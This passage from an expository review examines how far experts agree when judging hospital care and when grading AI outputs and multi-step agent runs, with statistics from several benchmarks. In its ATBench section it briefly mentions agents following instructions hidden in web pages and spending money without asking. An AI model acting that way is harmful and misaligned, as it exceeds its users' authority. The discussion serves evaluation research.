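A reviewer of a hospital death has to judge whether better care would have saved the patient. That requires a view on what was wrong with the patient, what the staff should have done and whether it would have worked. If two reviewers agree on each of these questions 80% of the time, and agreement on one is independent of agreement on the others, they agree on all three about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51).

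The Institute of Medicine, a US advisory body, relied on judgements of this kind when it estimated that medical errors kill up to 98,000 hospital patients a year. *How many deaths are due to medical error?*, a review of the evidence for that estimate, found that the underlying studies had not defined preventable events or formally assessed how reliably reviewers could identify them.

In a 2001 study by Hayward and Hofer, 14 specialists in internal medicine reviewed 111 deaths at seven US veterans' hospitals. They produced 383 reviews, or between three and four per death, according to the news report *Errors in the report on medical errors?* (2001). According to California Healthline's *JAMA Study Refutes IOM Report Estimates of Medical Errors*, the reviewers judged that optimal care could have prevented 22.7% of the deaths, but they rated only 6% as probably or definitely preventable. They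 did not all agree on which deaths those were or how the patients would have fared. The main difference between the two percentages is how sure a reviewer has to be.

Disagreement can also inflate a count of preventable deaths. Suppose that better care would have saved 2 of every 100 patients who died. A reviewer who recognises both, but wrongly marks 5% of the other 98 as preventable, will report about seven preventable deaths, about five of them false. The rarer the problem reviewers are looking for, the larger the share of their findings that will be false. A second reviewer whose mistakes were independent of the first's would reject nearly all of the five.

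A critic in the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation's newsletter (2001) suspected that some of Hayward and Hofer's reviewers unconsciously wanted to show that hospitals were safer than people said. The critic was also struck by how close their 6% came to the 8% in an earlier and much larger study. But similar totals don't show that reviewers agree on individual cases, because two panels with the same judging habits can report the same percentage of preventable deaths while picking different patients.

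In a malpractice claim, a court may hear one expert's opinion of whether a doctor's care was acceptable. Posner, Caplan and Cheney (1996), in *Variation in Expert Opinion in Medical Malpractice Review*, class such testimony as implicit assessment, meaning that the expert applies a personal standard without stating it. In explicit assessment, the criteria are written down before the review begins. Hospital researchers often use a compromise, the "structured implicit" review, in which doctors follow guidelines but still give subjective opinions. *Identifying adverse events caused by medical care* (1996) used this method to study agreement in 7,533 pairs of reviews of New York hospital records by 127 physicians.

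In *Peer reviewer agreement for major anesthetic mishaps* (1988), 42 anaesthesiologists used a standard procedure to review 48 reports of mishaps. They agreed more than chance would predict on whether the care was appropriate and whether someone had made an error (p < 0.0001). The p-value means the agreement was unlikely to be due to chance, but it doesn't measure how strong the agreement was. If every anaesthesiologist reviewed every report, even a kappa of 0.05 would give a p-value that low. The paper expressed hope that the specialty was ready for broadly recognised standards of care, but supporting that would require a measure of how much the reviewers agreed.

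### Clear cases and written standards

Comparisons within a single study are the best guide to what clinicians agree on, because the judges and the statistic stay the same. In the three comparisons here, agreement was higher when a finding that everyone could see settled the question. Bystritsky and colleagues' reviewers agreed fairly well on definitive therapy, which doctors choose once they know what they are treating (kappa 0.53), but barely better than chance on empirical therapy, which doctors start before they know (0.12). Kappa was 0.45 for patients with positive laboratory cultures or similar tests and 0.14 for those with negative ones. Pieroh and colleagues' experienced surgeons matched a reference surgeon on 98.5% of the mildest fractures, but on only 66% of the type where the recommendation depends on mobility.

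Written standards can have a similar effect. Bystritsky and colleagues cite an earlier study of antibiotic reviews in which kappa began at 0.01, rose to 0.34 after reviewers discussed the cases, and reached 0.74 when they applied guidelines uniformly. In another study they cite, reviewers judged only whether a prescription followed the guideline, and kappa was 0.75 among physicians and 0.82 among pharmacists. Rhee and colleagues mention chart reviews of severe sepsis with kappas of 0.6 to 0.8. The reviewers had trained on shared cases, filled in standard forms and tried to reconcile their differences.

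The drawback to those gains is that the reviewers are answering a narrower question. A prescription can follow the guideline and still be wrong for the patient, and the guideline itself can be wrong.

Even a short question can be poorly defined. The Mannheim doctors agreed almost perfectly on sepsis but only slightly on whether they suspected an infection, even though sepsis requires one. Over the year, they answered yes to suspected infection on fewer than 6% of the questionnaires that recorded septic shock, presumably because most of those infections had already been confirmed. A doctor who took "suspected" to include "confirmed" would have answered very differently. Because nearly all the answers were no, alpha would also have been low for the same reason that kappa was low in the study of dogs' eyes.

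The evidence is mixed on whether doctors agree more about diagnoses than about appropriateness. Rhee's intensivists agreed less on the diagnosis of four unclear patients (0.11) than Bystritsky's reviewers did on the quality of antibiotic treatment (0.27). How clear the case is seems to matter at least as much as the kind of question. Preventability is probably the hardest of these judgements because it combines the uncertainty in both diagnosis and treatment with a guess about what would have happened otherwise.

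### What a vignette or a chart leaves out

A vignette gives every doctor the same facts, so it is good for isolating differences in interpretation, but it excludes differences that arise when doctors gather facts for themselves. Rhee's intensivists couldn't examine the patient, order another test, or give some fluid and reassess an hour later. Lindner and colleagues regard examination, watchful waiting and consultation as part of reaching a diagnosis, and a vignette allows none of them. At the bedside, two doctors who disagree at first may agree later that day, or they may order different tests and disagree more.

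Agreement on a diagnosis also doesn't show that doctors would treat the patient alike. In Lopansri and colleagues' study, the outside experts and the investigators agreed unanimously that 106 patients had SIRS rather than sepsis, yet 60 of them had received antibiotics. The antibiotics weren't necessarily a mistake, since the treating doctors had to act before the results came back. Disagreement about a label can be harmless, because a patient whom one doctor calls septic and another severely septic may well get the same drugs from both.

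The clinicians whose care is under review write the charts, and they may leave out options they considered and rejected. Bystritsky's reviewers reported difficulties with missing documentation and with doubt about whether the infection was real. Reviewers of a finished case also usually know how it ended. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) ran a controlled trial to test whether this knowledge influences reviewers' judgments.

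Medical charts don't record what would have happened under different care. All 14 of Hayward and Hofer's reviewers could therefore have agreed that a death was preventable and been wrong, and the chart would not have shown the error.

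## How far specialists agree when grading AI systems

Specialists who grade an AI system avoid some of the difficulties of reviewing hospital charts, because they can read everything the system wrote and the developer can set the criteria in advance. They still disagree often. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, most published figures fall between about 0.4 and 0.9. Differences in how specialists judge the outputs explain only part of that range, since the grading scale and the mix of good and bad outputs can affect the figure just as much.

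### Pass or fail on 29,511 cases

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests how well language models answer health questions. Doctors wrote the criteria for marking the answers. A criterion might be that the answer tells someone with chest pain to call an ambulance. For one part of the dataset, two or more doctors read the same conversation, answer and criterion, and each recorded whether the answer met the criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 of these grades, which 186 doctors gave on 29,511 cases (a case is one criterion applied to one answer). The doctors gave a pass in 77.0% of the grades and disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

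Two doctors who each passed 77% of cases at random would disagree on 2 × 0.77 × 0.23 = 35.4% of them. The observed disagreement was 22.5%, so kappa is about 1 − 0.225/0.354 = 0.36, similar to the figures for doctors judging one another's treatment decisions.

Borgohain and Mariathas attribute 2.4% of the variance to the doctor and 15.8% to the criterion, and leave 81.8% in a residual. The split rate can be used to roughly separate noise from real differences between answers. When two doctors grade the same case, the squared gap between their grades is 1 if they split and 0 if they agree, so the average squared gap equals the split rate, 0.225. Half of that, about 0.11, is the variance between doctors on the same case. The total variance is 0.18, so disagreement makes up about 62% of it and real differences between cases about 38%. Overall strictness explains only 2.4 of the 62 points, which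 leaves roughly 60 points of pattern and occasion noise. At least 22 points of the residual can't be noise, and come from some answers meeting their criteria and others not.

The 38% is also the right figure to compare with MedHELM, another medical benchmark, where the ICC between clinicians was 0.43. An ICC is the share of variance that comes from the cases, and on that measure the two benchmarks are close, at 0.38 and 0.43. Borgohain and Mariathas instead compare the 0.43 with their own 2.4%, which is the share that comes from the graders, and suggest that pass/fail grades may hide some of the structure.

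A grader share of 2.4% shows that few doctors are much stricter or more lenient than the rest, not that doctors are interchangeable. In the invented example of the three sepsis plans, two camps of experts ranked the plans in opposite orders, yet strictness accounted for only about 4% of the spread. In one check, Borgohain and Mariathas allowed each doctor to be strict on some criteria and lenient on others, and the criterion's share of the variance fell by half from 15.8%. Doctors' individual readings of particular criteria would then account for about 8% of the variance, three times as much as overall strictness.

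Without repeat grades, the data can't show how much of the disagreement is stable. The panels were also small. Exactly two doctors graded 94.1% of cases, and a 1–1 split between them doesn't show whether one made a mistake or the whole profession is evenly divided on the point.

It was also hard to predict which cases would split. The disagreement rate varied between 19.2% and 30.0% across HealthBench's seven themes, and was highest for "context seeking". No two of the 26 medical specialties differed reliably. Seven doctors were unusually strict or lenient, but dropping their votes lowered the overall rate by only 0.06 percentage points. Given one split case and one unanimous case, a statistical model that used features such as the length of the answer and the wording of the criterion picked out the split one 58% of the time, little better than the 50% expected from guessing. A developer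 who wants extra graders for doubtful cases would do better to collect two grades and see whether they differ than to try to predict disagreement.

### Missing facts and uncertain medicine

In a separate exercise, doctors tagged 711 HealthBench prompts by the kind of uncertainty each contained. These prompts account for 8,526 of the graded cases.

| Kind of prompt | Cases | Share that split |
|---|---|---|
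| No uncertainty | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only the medicine is uncertain | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Information missing or wording ambiguous | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Doctors disagreed roughly twice as often when information was missing, but there was no detectable difference when the medicine itself was uncertain. A second set of tags showed a similar but weaker effect of missing information. Doctors disagreed on 35.3% of cases where the prompt lacked enough context and on 25.8% where it had enough.

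Surprisingly, doctors didn't split more on questions that medicine hasn't settled, perhaps because of what they were grading. They split 19.2% of the time overall on the tagged cases, exactly the rate for HealthBench's hedging theme, so these are probably that theme's cases, in which the criteria concern how an answer handles uncertainty. Two doctors who would treat a patient differently can still agree that an answer should have stated how limited the evidence was. The 13.4% is therefore weak evidence that experts would agree on a treatment decision in a disputed area such as sepsis.

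The prompts with missing information may also differ from the others in other ways. A direct test would be to supply the missing facts and ask the doctors to grade again, but nobody did this. As a rough guide to what such a test might show, suppose the doctors had disagreed on the prompts with missing information only as often as on the others. The overall disagreement rate in this subset would have fallen from 19.2% to 13.3%, a drop of just under a third. That improvement would be worthwhile and would take a developer little more than careful case-writing, but most of the disagreement would remain.

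### Agents that act over several steps

HealthBench's doctors graded single answers. In *Seeing Is Not Acting* (Ding, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), clinicians graded whole runs by agents that managed simulated hospital stays built from real records. At each turn the agent saw the current evidence and chose one action, such as searching the record, ordering a test or starting a treatment, and the simulation returned the result. Four language models each attempted the same ten cases, with a limit of 40 actions in nine cases and 20 in the other.

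Two senior clinicians read all 40 runs turn by turn, without knowing which model had produced each one, and marked them on a scale from 1 to 7 that had a written description for every mark. A 1 meant unsafe or incoherent care with essentially no useful progress, a 4 meant adequate care with clear gaps, and a 7 meant complete, timely and safe management. Before any discussion, their weighted kappa was 0.82 and their ICC was 0.88.

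The 0.88 is probably the reliability of the two clinicians' average mark. On the same data, an ICC for one grader nearly equals a kappa with squared penalties, so the 0.82 is the better guide to the reliability of a single clinician's mark. Ding and colleagues give the 0.82 a 95% interval of 0.80 to 0.87, which is narrow for 40 runs. A standard approximation that treats the runs as independent would give about 0.7 to 0.9.

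The runs differed in obvious ways. Only one of the 40 reached the end of its case. Nine of the ten runs by Gemini 3.6 Flash stopped after repeated invalid commands, one of them after three actions, and the four models' average marks ranged from 2.3 to 4.4. The descriptions of the four lowest marks all refer to the agent's progress. Two clinicians could therefore have agreed well by judging how far each agent got, even if they would have disagreed about particular drugs or tests. The clinicians also identified the first decisive failure in each run, but the reliability figures cover only the overall mark.

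*Constructing and Evaluating Clinical Reasoning Trajectories for Medical Agent* (Zhu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) covers written reasoning, usually two to five steps long, but not actions. Three specialists in geriatric medicine each rated 300 pieces of reasoning about how ill an elderly patient was, giving marks from 1 to 5 for evidence, traceability, hallucination (invented facts) and overall professionalism. To validate an automated quality score, the researchers compared each doctor's ratings with the score rather than with the other doctors' ratings. Kendall's tau, a measure of how similarly two judges rank the same items, was 0.28 to 0.46 between the score and two of the doctors on every dimension except hallucination. The third doctor's rankings matched the score less well.

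Those correlations don't measure how much the doctors agreed with each other. If two doctors' marks each have an ordinary correlation of 0.4 with the same score, their correlation with each other could be anywhere from −0.68 to 1. One published example suggests that agreement was imperfect. For a 95-year-old man with chest pain, the doctors' average mark was higher for the reasoning that the automated score placed last (3.33) than for the one it placed second (2.67). Zhu and colleagues note that the doctors disagreed, and attribute the third doctor's weaker match with the automated score to an idiosyncratic style of evaluation. But the figures would look the same if that doctor was careful and the automated score was poor.

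### Notes, exam answers and checklists

A shared rubric can hide disagreement over what belongs in it. Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, reveal that disagreement by having two clinicians write separate rubrics for the same case. The cases were 823 segments of medical consultations, most of them real. An AI system that listens to consultations and updates patients' records wrote the notes to be graded. Each clinician picked the best and worst of three to five notes, then wrote weighted criteria. The researchers accepted a rubric only if a language model applying it scored the clinician's best note above the worst in all three runs.

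The language model then used each clinician's rubric to rank ten notes per case. The clinicians didn't score these notes themselves. The researchers did this for seven versions of the system and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The median tau between the two clinicians' rubrics was between 0.47 and 0.57 for the first four versions and between 0.38 and 0.43 for the last three.

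The clinicians and their rubrics stayed the same between versions, as did the model that applied the rubrics, but the notes improved. Their median score rose from about 84% to about 95%, with at least a quarter of them at or near full marks. Once most notes are good, their order depends on small differences, and one clinician described the search for a gap between best and worst as finding "a distinction without meaningful difference". Shah and colleagues call this ceiling compression, and their study demonstrates it most clearly among these studies because only the notes changed.

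The tau values may overstate how much clinicians agree about quality. Every rubric had to include criteria on completeness and on not repeating what was already in the chart, so any two rubrics overlapped. The task was to judge whether a note recorded a consultation faithfully, which is easier to check than whether the treatment was right. The company that makes the system funded the work and employed several of the researchers.

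In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026), ten doctors marked language models' answers to German medical exam questions as correct or incorrect, with the official answer on the screen. Doctors who lacked the expertise to judge an answer could abstain. They had no joint training and didn't discuss the answers. On the 200 questions that all ten marked, kappa averaged 0.61 across pairs of doctors.

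The same doctors also rated each question as easy, medium or hard, and Krippendorff's alpha for those ratings was only 0.21. Agreement on correctness was measured with a different statistic, but the gap is large enough to suggest that much of that agreement came from having the official answer on the screen. The doctors had no such reference for difficulty, so their ratings depended on what each of them knew.

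In *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), two groups of Chinese doctors, one of 90 and one of 45, checked the same answers by 11 language models against 30 pass/fail criteria per case, which gave 82,500 pairs of decisions. Agreement averaged 0.77 across the models on macro-F1, which is the average of how well the groups match on "met" and on "not met". Both groups marked about half of the criteria as met, so guessing would score about 0.5, and 0.77 corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.54.

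Agreement among the doctors varied with which model's answers they were grading. Macro-F1 was 0.84 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.71 for Kimi K2.5. Zheng and colleagues attribute the low figures to answers that were broadly plausible but left a point implicit, such as when to seek emergency care. One doctor may give credit for an implied warning while another requires it to be stated. That explanation is likely, but the set of graders also differed between models. In the group of 45 doctors, at least 21 graded each of the four models with the highest agreement, while no more than 12 graded any of the others.

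### What the experts would have done themselves

Experts who agree on a grade might still have acted differently from one another. To set a pass mark, Zheng and colleagues asked doctors at leading hospitals to answer 285 of the cases, and had other doctors mark the answers against the rubrics. The answers met 34% of the criteria, or about 10 out of 30. Brevity must explain some of the shortfall, because a busy doctor won't write down everything on a checklist. The researchers had also removed the cases that were easiest for language models. Even so, a rubric with 30 expert criteria evidently includes many points that another expert wouldn't think to mention.

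Ding and colleagues found something similar when three doctors worked through 50 decision points from the hospital stays. At each point, the doctors saw only the record up to that time and listed the next actions they considered appropriate. The researchers scored these lists against a reference that a panel of 20 doctors had reviewed. A score of 100 meant that a list contained every reference action and nothing else. The three doctors scored 27, 34 and 43, while the language models averaged 16 on the same points.

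A doctor can lose marks by leaving out something obvious or by lumping two actions together, so these scores don't directly measure disagreement. But the contrast with the 0.82 matters to anyone who plans to turn grades into a reward, because two clinicians may agree that a run deserves 3 out of 7 and still disagree about what the agent should have done next.

### Professional work outside medicine

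The broadest figure for other professions comes from *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of work tasks in 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks based on their own jobs. The tasks take an expert seven hours on average. For 220 of them, other experts in the same occupation ranked unlabelled finished work by people and by language models. A single comparison took more than an hour. Two experts agreed 71% of the time.

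If every comparison had a winner and either side was equally likely to win, chance agreement would be 50%, and the 71% agreement among GDPval's experts would give a kappa of 0.42. Ties would lower chance agreement and raise kappa somewhat. A Kendall's tau of 0.42 means that two rankings put 71% of pairs in the same order, so GDPval's experts agreed about as well as the clinicians' rubrics did on the later, better notes.

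Agreement of 71% could arise in two very different ways. If each comparison has a right answer and experts miss it independently, each expert must be right about 82% of the time, because 0.82² + 0.18² ≈ 0.71. The same figure would arise if experts made no mistakes but each applied a consistent personal standard, and the profession split 82 to 18 on every comparison. The first explanation seems likelier for arithmetic errors in a spreadsheet and the second for the look of a slide deck. GDPval's graders considered both accuracy and presentation.

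Patwardhan and colleagues also trained an automated grader, which agreed with the human experts 66% of the time. They describe this as only 5% below the rate at which the experts agreed with each other. If all the disagreement is error, the grader is right about 75% of the time and a human expert about 82%, so the gap in accuracy is about 7 points, slightly larger than the gap in agreement.

GDPval's 71% agreement rate covers all the occupations together, so it doesn't show whether, say, accountants agree with each other more than designers do. It also measures agreement only on finished work. An agent may have taken dozens of steps to produce a report, but the experts compared only the reports.

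Agreement was high in one of the two smaller non-medical studies described earlier and low in the other. Liu and colleagues' experts reached an ICC of 0.88 on robot runs of mixed quality, whereas Ma and colleagues' cybersecurity experts reached alphas of only 0.51 and 0.59 on reasoning that mostly earned top marks.

### Why the figures range so widely

The last column of this table roughly converts the main results to a common scale, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The conversions for GDPval and ClinConsensus assume the two outcomes are equally common.

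| Study | What the expert provided | Published figure | Agreement beyond chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borgohain and Mariathas | Pass or fail on one criterion | 22.5% of cases split | 0.36 |
| Shah and colleagues | A rubric for ranking ten notes | tau 0.38 to 0.57 | 0.38 to 0.57 |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | A choice between finished pieces of work | 71% agreement | 0.42 |
| Zheng and colleagues | Pass or fail on one criterion | macro-F1 0.71 to 0.84 | 0.41 to 0.67 |
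| Philipp and colleagues | Correct or incorrect, with the answer shown | kappa 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Ding and colleagues | A mark from 1 to 7 for a whole run | weighted kappa 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Liu and colleagues | A score from 1 to 10 for a robot's run | ICC(2,1) 0.88 | 0.88 |

Differences in the scale and the spread of quality could produce nearly the whole gap between the top and bottom of the table, so the table doesn't show that the experts at the bottom were more than twice as consistent as those at the top.

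The marks of the clinicians who read the hospital runs had a reliability of 0.82, so their error variance was 0.18/0.82 = 0.22 times the variance between runs. If the standard deviation of run quality were halved and the error variance stayed the same, the variance between runs would fall to a quarter, and reliability would fall to 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.22) = 0.53.

The scale matters because marks of 4 and 5 are a near miss on a scale from 1 to 7 but a complete disagreement when runs can only pass or fail and the pass mark is 5. Imagine that the two graders could only pass or fail the original, varied runs, with the pass mark at the middle of the range. If their marks followed a bell curve, they would agree on 81% of runs, and kappa would be 0.61. With both a narrower set of runs and pass/fail grades, kappa would be 0.36, the same as for HealthBench. The two published figures are therefore not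 evidence that HealthBench's doctors would have fallen short of 0.82 on the hospital runs, though this doesn't prove they would have reached it.

An agent that learns from expert grades should produce fewer obvious failures as it improves, so the experts will increasingly compare good runs with other good runs. Because this narrows the spread of quality, a developer who measures agreement only once, on an early version, will overestimate the reliability of later grades. Shah and colleagues recommend publishing the spread of scores next to any agreement figure, which would at least let readers notice the problem.

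A reference also helps graders agree. The German doctors had one for correctness but not for difficulty, and they agreed far better on correctness. A form alone isn't enough. Shah and colleagues cite an emergency department study in which graders using a general nine-item form for clinical notes agreed hardly better than chance. The form has the same items for every patient, so each grader has to decide what a thorough or useful note would contain for that patient.

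Prior calibration, in which graders mark practice cases together and discuss their differences, is the least tested of the likely causes, because none of the studies in this group compared graders with and without it. The German doctors reached 0.61 without calibration, so a clear question and a reference answer can evidently produce considerable agreement on their own. The best evidence that discussion helps comes from the antibiotic reviews described earlier.

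Using more graders can make agreement look higher or lower, depending on the measure. When Philipp and colleagues compared each doctor with the consensus of the others, kappa was 0.71, against 0.61 between pairs of doctors, because a consensus contains less individual error than one person's grade. But the share of cases on which graders split rises as more are added. If each grader departs from the usual verdict 12% of the time, two graders will split on 21% of cases and ten will split on 72%. HealthBench's 22.5% would have been much higher with a larger panel.

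A narrow spread of quality or a crude scale pulls agreement towards 0, the level expected by chance. Agreement clearly below 0 can only come from luck or from graders applying conflicting standards. When three psychiatrists graded chatbot replies, some of their alphas were negative.

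## What changes when a whole sequence is graded

Most of those specialists graded a single answer, note or finished report. An expert who grades a ten-step run has ten chances to disagree with a colleague, usually knows how the run ended, and may have preferred a different route from the second step onwards. Good agreement on single answers is therefore a poor guide to agreement on whole runs.

### How small differences add up

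Suppose two experts pass or fail each step of a ten-step trajectory, and agree on any one step with probability 0.9. If agreement at each step were independent of agreement at the others, they would agree on all ten steps with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. For 20 steps, the probability would be 12%.

Disagreements tend to cluster in certain trajectories because the same two people judge the same case throughout. If they disagree about fluids, they will probably disagree at every step that involves fluids, and if the case is simple they may not disagree at all. The 35% figure, which assumes that steps are independent, is therefore too low. For example, if half the trajectories are easy, with 98% agreement per step, and half are hard, with 82%, the average is still 90%. But the experts now agree on all ten steps in 82% of the easy trajectories and 14% of the hard ones, or 48% overall. If experts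 who differ at one step always differ at all ten, they agree on every step in 90% of trajectories.

Bunching also makes the disagreements larger when they occur. If two experts' marks differ by one point at each step, in a random direction, their totals over ten steps will typically differ by about three points, because most of the differences cancel. If one expert is always a point stricter, the totals differ by ten. So a developer who assumes independence will overestimate how often experts disagree on a trajectory and underestimate how much their totals differ. Counting the trajectories with full agreement and comparing the totals directly is safer than estimating either from the agreement rate per step.

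### Agreeing that a run failed but not where

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, asked three experts in AI agents to find the cause of 184 failures by teams of language-model agents. For each one, the experts had to name the agent responsible and the step at which it made the "decisive error". An error at step t is decisive if correcting it would have rescued the run:

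Δ(t) = 1 if the run failed but would have succeeded with step t corrected, and 0 otherwise.

If several steps qualify, the earliest one counts. The experts worked from logs, so they had to imagine the corrected run.

The definition leaves room for dispute because it also assumes that the agents act correctly after the repaired step. Read literally, it selects the first mistake of any kind, since a run should succeed if that mistake is repaired and no others follow. But Zhang and colleagues also say the experts pick out the most severe mistakes, and admit that severity can be subjective. If one agent misreads a web page at step 3 and another approves the result at step 8 without checking it, one expert may blame the misreading and another the missing check.

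Each expert was unsure of 15% to 30% of their own labels. The other two voted on those labels, and all three discussed the remaining disagreements until everyone was persuaded. The work took 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per failure. Zhang and colleagues also tested language models from 2024 and early 2025 on the same task. The best method named the right agent 53.5% of the time but the right step only 14.2% of the time. A long log has many more steps than agents, so some of that gap would exist even if steps were no harder to judge.

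*ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether AI models can recognise unsafe behaviour by agents, had annotators identify what went wrong rather than when. Three computer science graduate students, who had done research on agent safety but were not specialists in the agents' various tasks, labelled 50 unsafe runs. Their labels matched the benchmark's final ones in 84.7% of cases for the source of the risk (such as an instruction hidden in a web page) and 84.7% for the resulting harm, but only 67.3% for the failure mode, meaning the kind of unsafe behaviour.

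Failure mode had 14 categories, some of them close in meaning, while risk source had eight and harm had ten. The students also had to choose one label even when two applied, as when an agent trusts a corrupted search result and then spends money without asking. Agreement between the students may have been lower than 67.3%. If two students each matched the final label that often, and their errors were independent, both would match it in only 45% of runs. They could also agree on the same wrong label, but this would have to happen often to raise their agreement to 67.3%.

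Reviewers who audited the whole benchmark changed about 13% of the existing failure-mode labels, whereas the students, who started from scratch, disagreed with the final labels 33% of the time. This may be because the reviewers were more practised, but people probably also accept a plausible label more readily than they would choose it themselves. Asking experts to correct a draft diagnosis is therefore likely to make agreement look higher than it is.

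The results seem more encouraging in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026), which sent 15 language models the same 30 messages, one per day, from a simulated user sliding into psychosis. Four trained psychology students rated each day's reply on a four-point scale, from treating the user's fears as ordinary questions about technology to treating them consistently as a clinical problem. Agreement between the raters, measured by ICC(2,1), was 0.82 for single days, 0.84 for the day on which a model first adopted a clinical view, and 0.92 for the start of a stable clinical view. Sterna and colleagues conclude that the raters disagreed about single days but not about when a model shifted to a clinical view.

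That conclusion is a little too strong. The models turned at very different times, from day 3 to day 26, and four never did. With cases so far apart, the ICC can be high even if raters differ by several days. The median gap between the earliest and latest rater was three days, and it was probably wider among the models that turned, since raters had little to dispute about the four that didn't. A three-day error over 30 days is small when ranking the models, but three days is a long time to leave someone in a crisis.

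Still, there are good reasons why a turn should be easier to locate than a decisive error. A lasting change produces new evidence every day, so a rater who misses it one day can catch it the next. The stable view required three consecutive days at the top of the scale, which may be why its ICC was higher. Raters also didn't have to imagine how events might otherwise have gone, because Sterna and colleagues calculated the turning days from the daily ratings. One rater's marks averaged about a third of a point higher than the others'. Over 30 days that would add about ten points to a total, but it would move a turning day only if it pushed a mark over the threshold earlier.

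The same raters agreed poorly when they had to spot an event directly, in this case the first time a model told the user to stop talking to it and seek professional help. Alpha was only 0.17, partly because some raters counted any referral to a professional, and the share of days flagged ranged from 6% to 38%. Sterna and colleagues then separated advice to seek help from advice to step away from the chatbot. Two coders applied the new definitions to a sample of days and agreed on 84% of them for advice to seek help and 95% for advice to step away. A clearer definition may also improve agreement about blame more than extra graders would.

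### Knowing how it ended

The controlled trial by Caplan and colleagues shows how much a known outcome can change a grade. They took 21 cases in which a patient had been injured under anaesthesia and wrote a second version of each, which described the same care but changed the injury from temporary to permanent or the reverse. They asked 112 anaesthesiologists, who didn't know the purpose of the study, to judge the care by their own standards of reasonable practice. Changing the injury from temporary to permanent lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and changing it from permanent to temporary raised the share by 28 points. The effect was statistically significant in 15 of the 21 pairs.

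Every patient in that trial came to some harm, so it doesn't show how the reviewers would have judged the care without knowing the outcome. Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024), in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, included that comparison. They gave 191 Dutch doctors four written cases, each with a good outcome, a bad outcome or none, assigned at random. The outcome made no detectable difference in the headache case, where the care was excellent. In the other three, it changed the share of doctors who called the care adequate:

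| Case and intended quality of care | Bad outcome | No outcome given | Good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain, good | 44% | 84% | 88% |
| Trauma, below average | 9% | 31% | 43% |
| Chest pain, poor | 5% | 8% | 24% |

Knowing that the patient had done badly led doctors to reject care that most would otherwise have accepted, and knowing of a good outcome seems to have made them more willing to accept care that most would have rejected. This is partly because the outcome changed what they thought was foreseeable. In the abdominal pain case, doctors who knew that the patient had done badly put the chance of a bad outcome at 32%, while those given no outcome put it at 15%.

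Telling graders to ignore the outcome is unlikely to stop it from affecting their grades. Baron and Hershey (1988) had people judge medical decisions and gambles, and told them they had all the relevant information available to the decision-maker. The participants still rated the decision-maker's thinking as better when the outcome was good, even though those who were asked said outcomes shouldn't count. A commentary on AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient safety website, recommends hiding the outcome from reviewers.

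Shared knowledge of the outcome can also make graders look more reliable than they are. If every run contained the same care as the abdominal pain case, but half ended well and half ended badly, two doctors might pass 88% of the good endings and 44% of the bad ones. If they otherwise judged independently, they would reach a kappa of 0.22 from the outcome alone, since the care never varies. Something similar may have happened with real malpractice files. Cooper reports in *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies* that pairs of reviewers showed fair to good agreement on the care of patients with permanent injuries but only slight agreement where the injury was temporary. He notes that the higher agreement on permanent injuries could reflect the reviewers' tendency to condemn care that ended in permanent harm.

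In training, hiding the outcome from graders also avoids counting survival twice when the reward already includes a bonus for it.

Even if the end of a trajectory is hidden, anyone who reads step 5 knows how step 4 turned out, because each step starts from the result of the one before. To blind graders fully, a developer has to reveal the record one step at a time and lock each grade before showing more. Ding and colleagues did this when they built the reference answers for their hospital cases. They also distinguished when an event happened from when its result became available. If a blood sample taken on Monday produces a result on Wednesday, someone judging Tuesday's treatment shouldn't see that result.

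This procedure is slow, and it discards information that graders could properly use. In some of the *ATBench* runs, the agent acquires a permission or stores data early on, which looks harmless until a later step exploits it. A grader who hasn't seen the later step will probably pass the early one. Graders also can't say which step caused a failure unless they know that the run failed. But a developer who investigates only failures will miss the poor decisions that happened to end well, a problem Plaum and colleagues raise about hospital reviews.

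One compromise is for graders to record one grade before they see the outcome and another afterwards. The first grade can serve as the reward, and the second, along with the grader's reasons for any change, can help find errors that were invisible at the time.

### More than one good route

Experts can disagree about a trajectory even when neither the agent nor any expert has made a mistake. For example, Expert 4 favours early vasopressors, but at step two the agent gives more fluid instead. At step three, the patient's blood pressure is still low and the agent starts a vasopressor. Expert 4 might pass step three because it is the right treatment for the patient's current condition, or fail it because it came four hours late. Fan and colleagues' rule for steps that follow from an error doesn't settle which grade to give, because the fluid at step two was a defensible choice.

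The number of acceptable trajectories grows quickly with the number of steps. With two acceptable options at each of ten steps, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, acceptable trajectories. Two experts who chose between the options at random would follow the same trajectory about once in a thousand attempts, although each would accept the other's. Asking experts what they would have done therefore makes them seem far more divided than asking what they would accept.

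Some researchers have worded their questions to allow for this. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, participants rated whether "other reasonably careful medical practitioners" could have made the same treatment decision. In *Appropriateness of Initial Course of Action in the Management of Blunt Trauma*, two experts judged each patient's whole course of treatment as appropriate or inappropriate, and the researchers deliberately gave them no model plan for comparison. But the experts saw the full list of injuries from a later scan, so they judged whether the treatment suited the injuries as well as whether it was sensible at the time.

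Even a fair question about a single step has a gap in it, because a step's value depends on what happens next. In reinforcement learning, the value of action a in situation s is the expected sum of rewards from that point on:

Q(s, a) is the expected value of r_t + r_{t+1} + … + r_T if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows a given policy.

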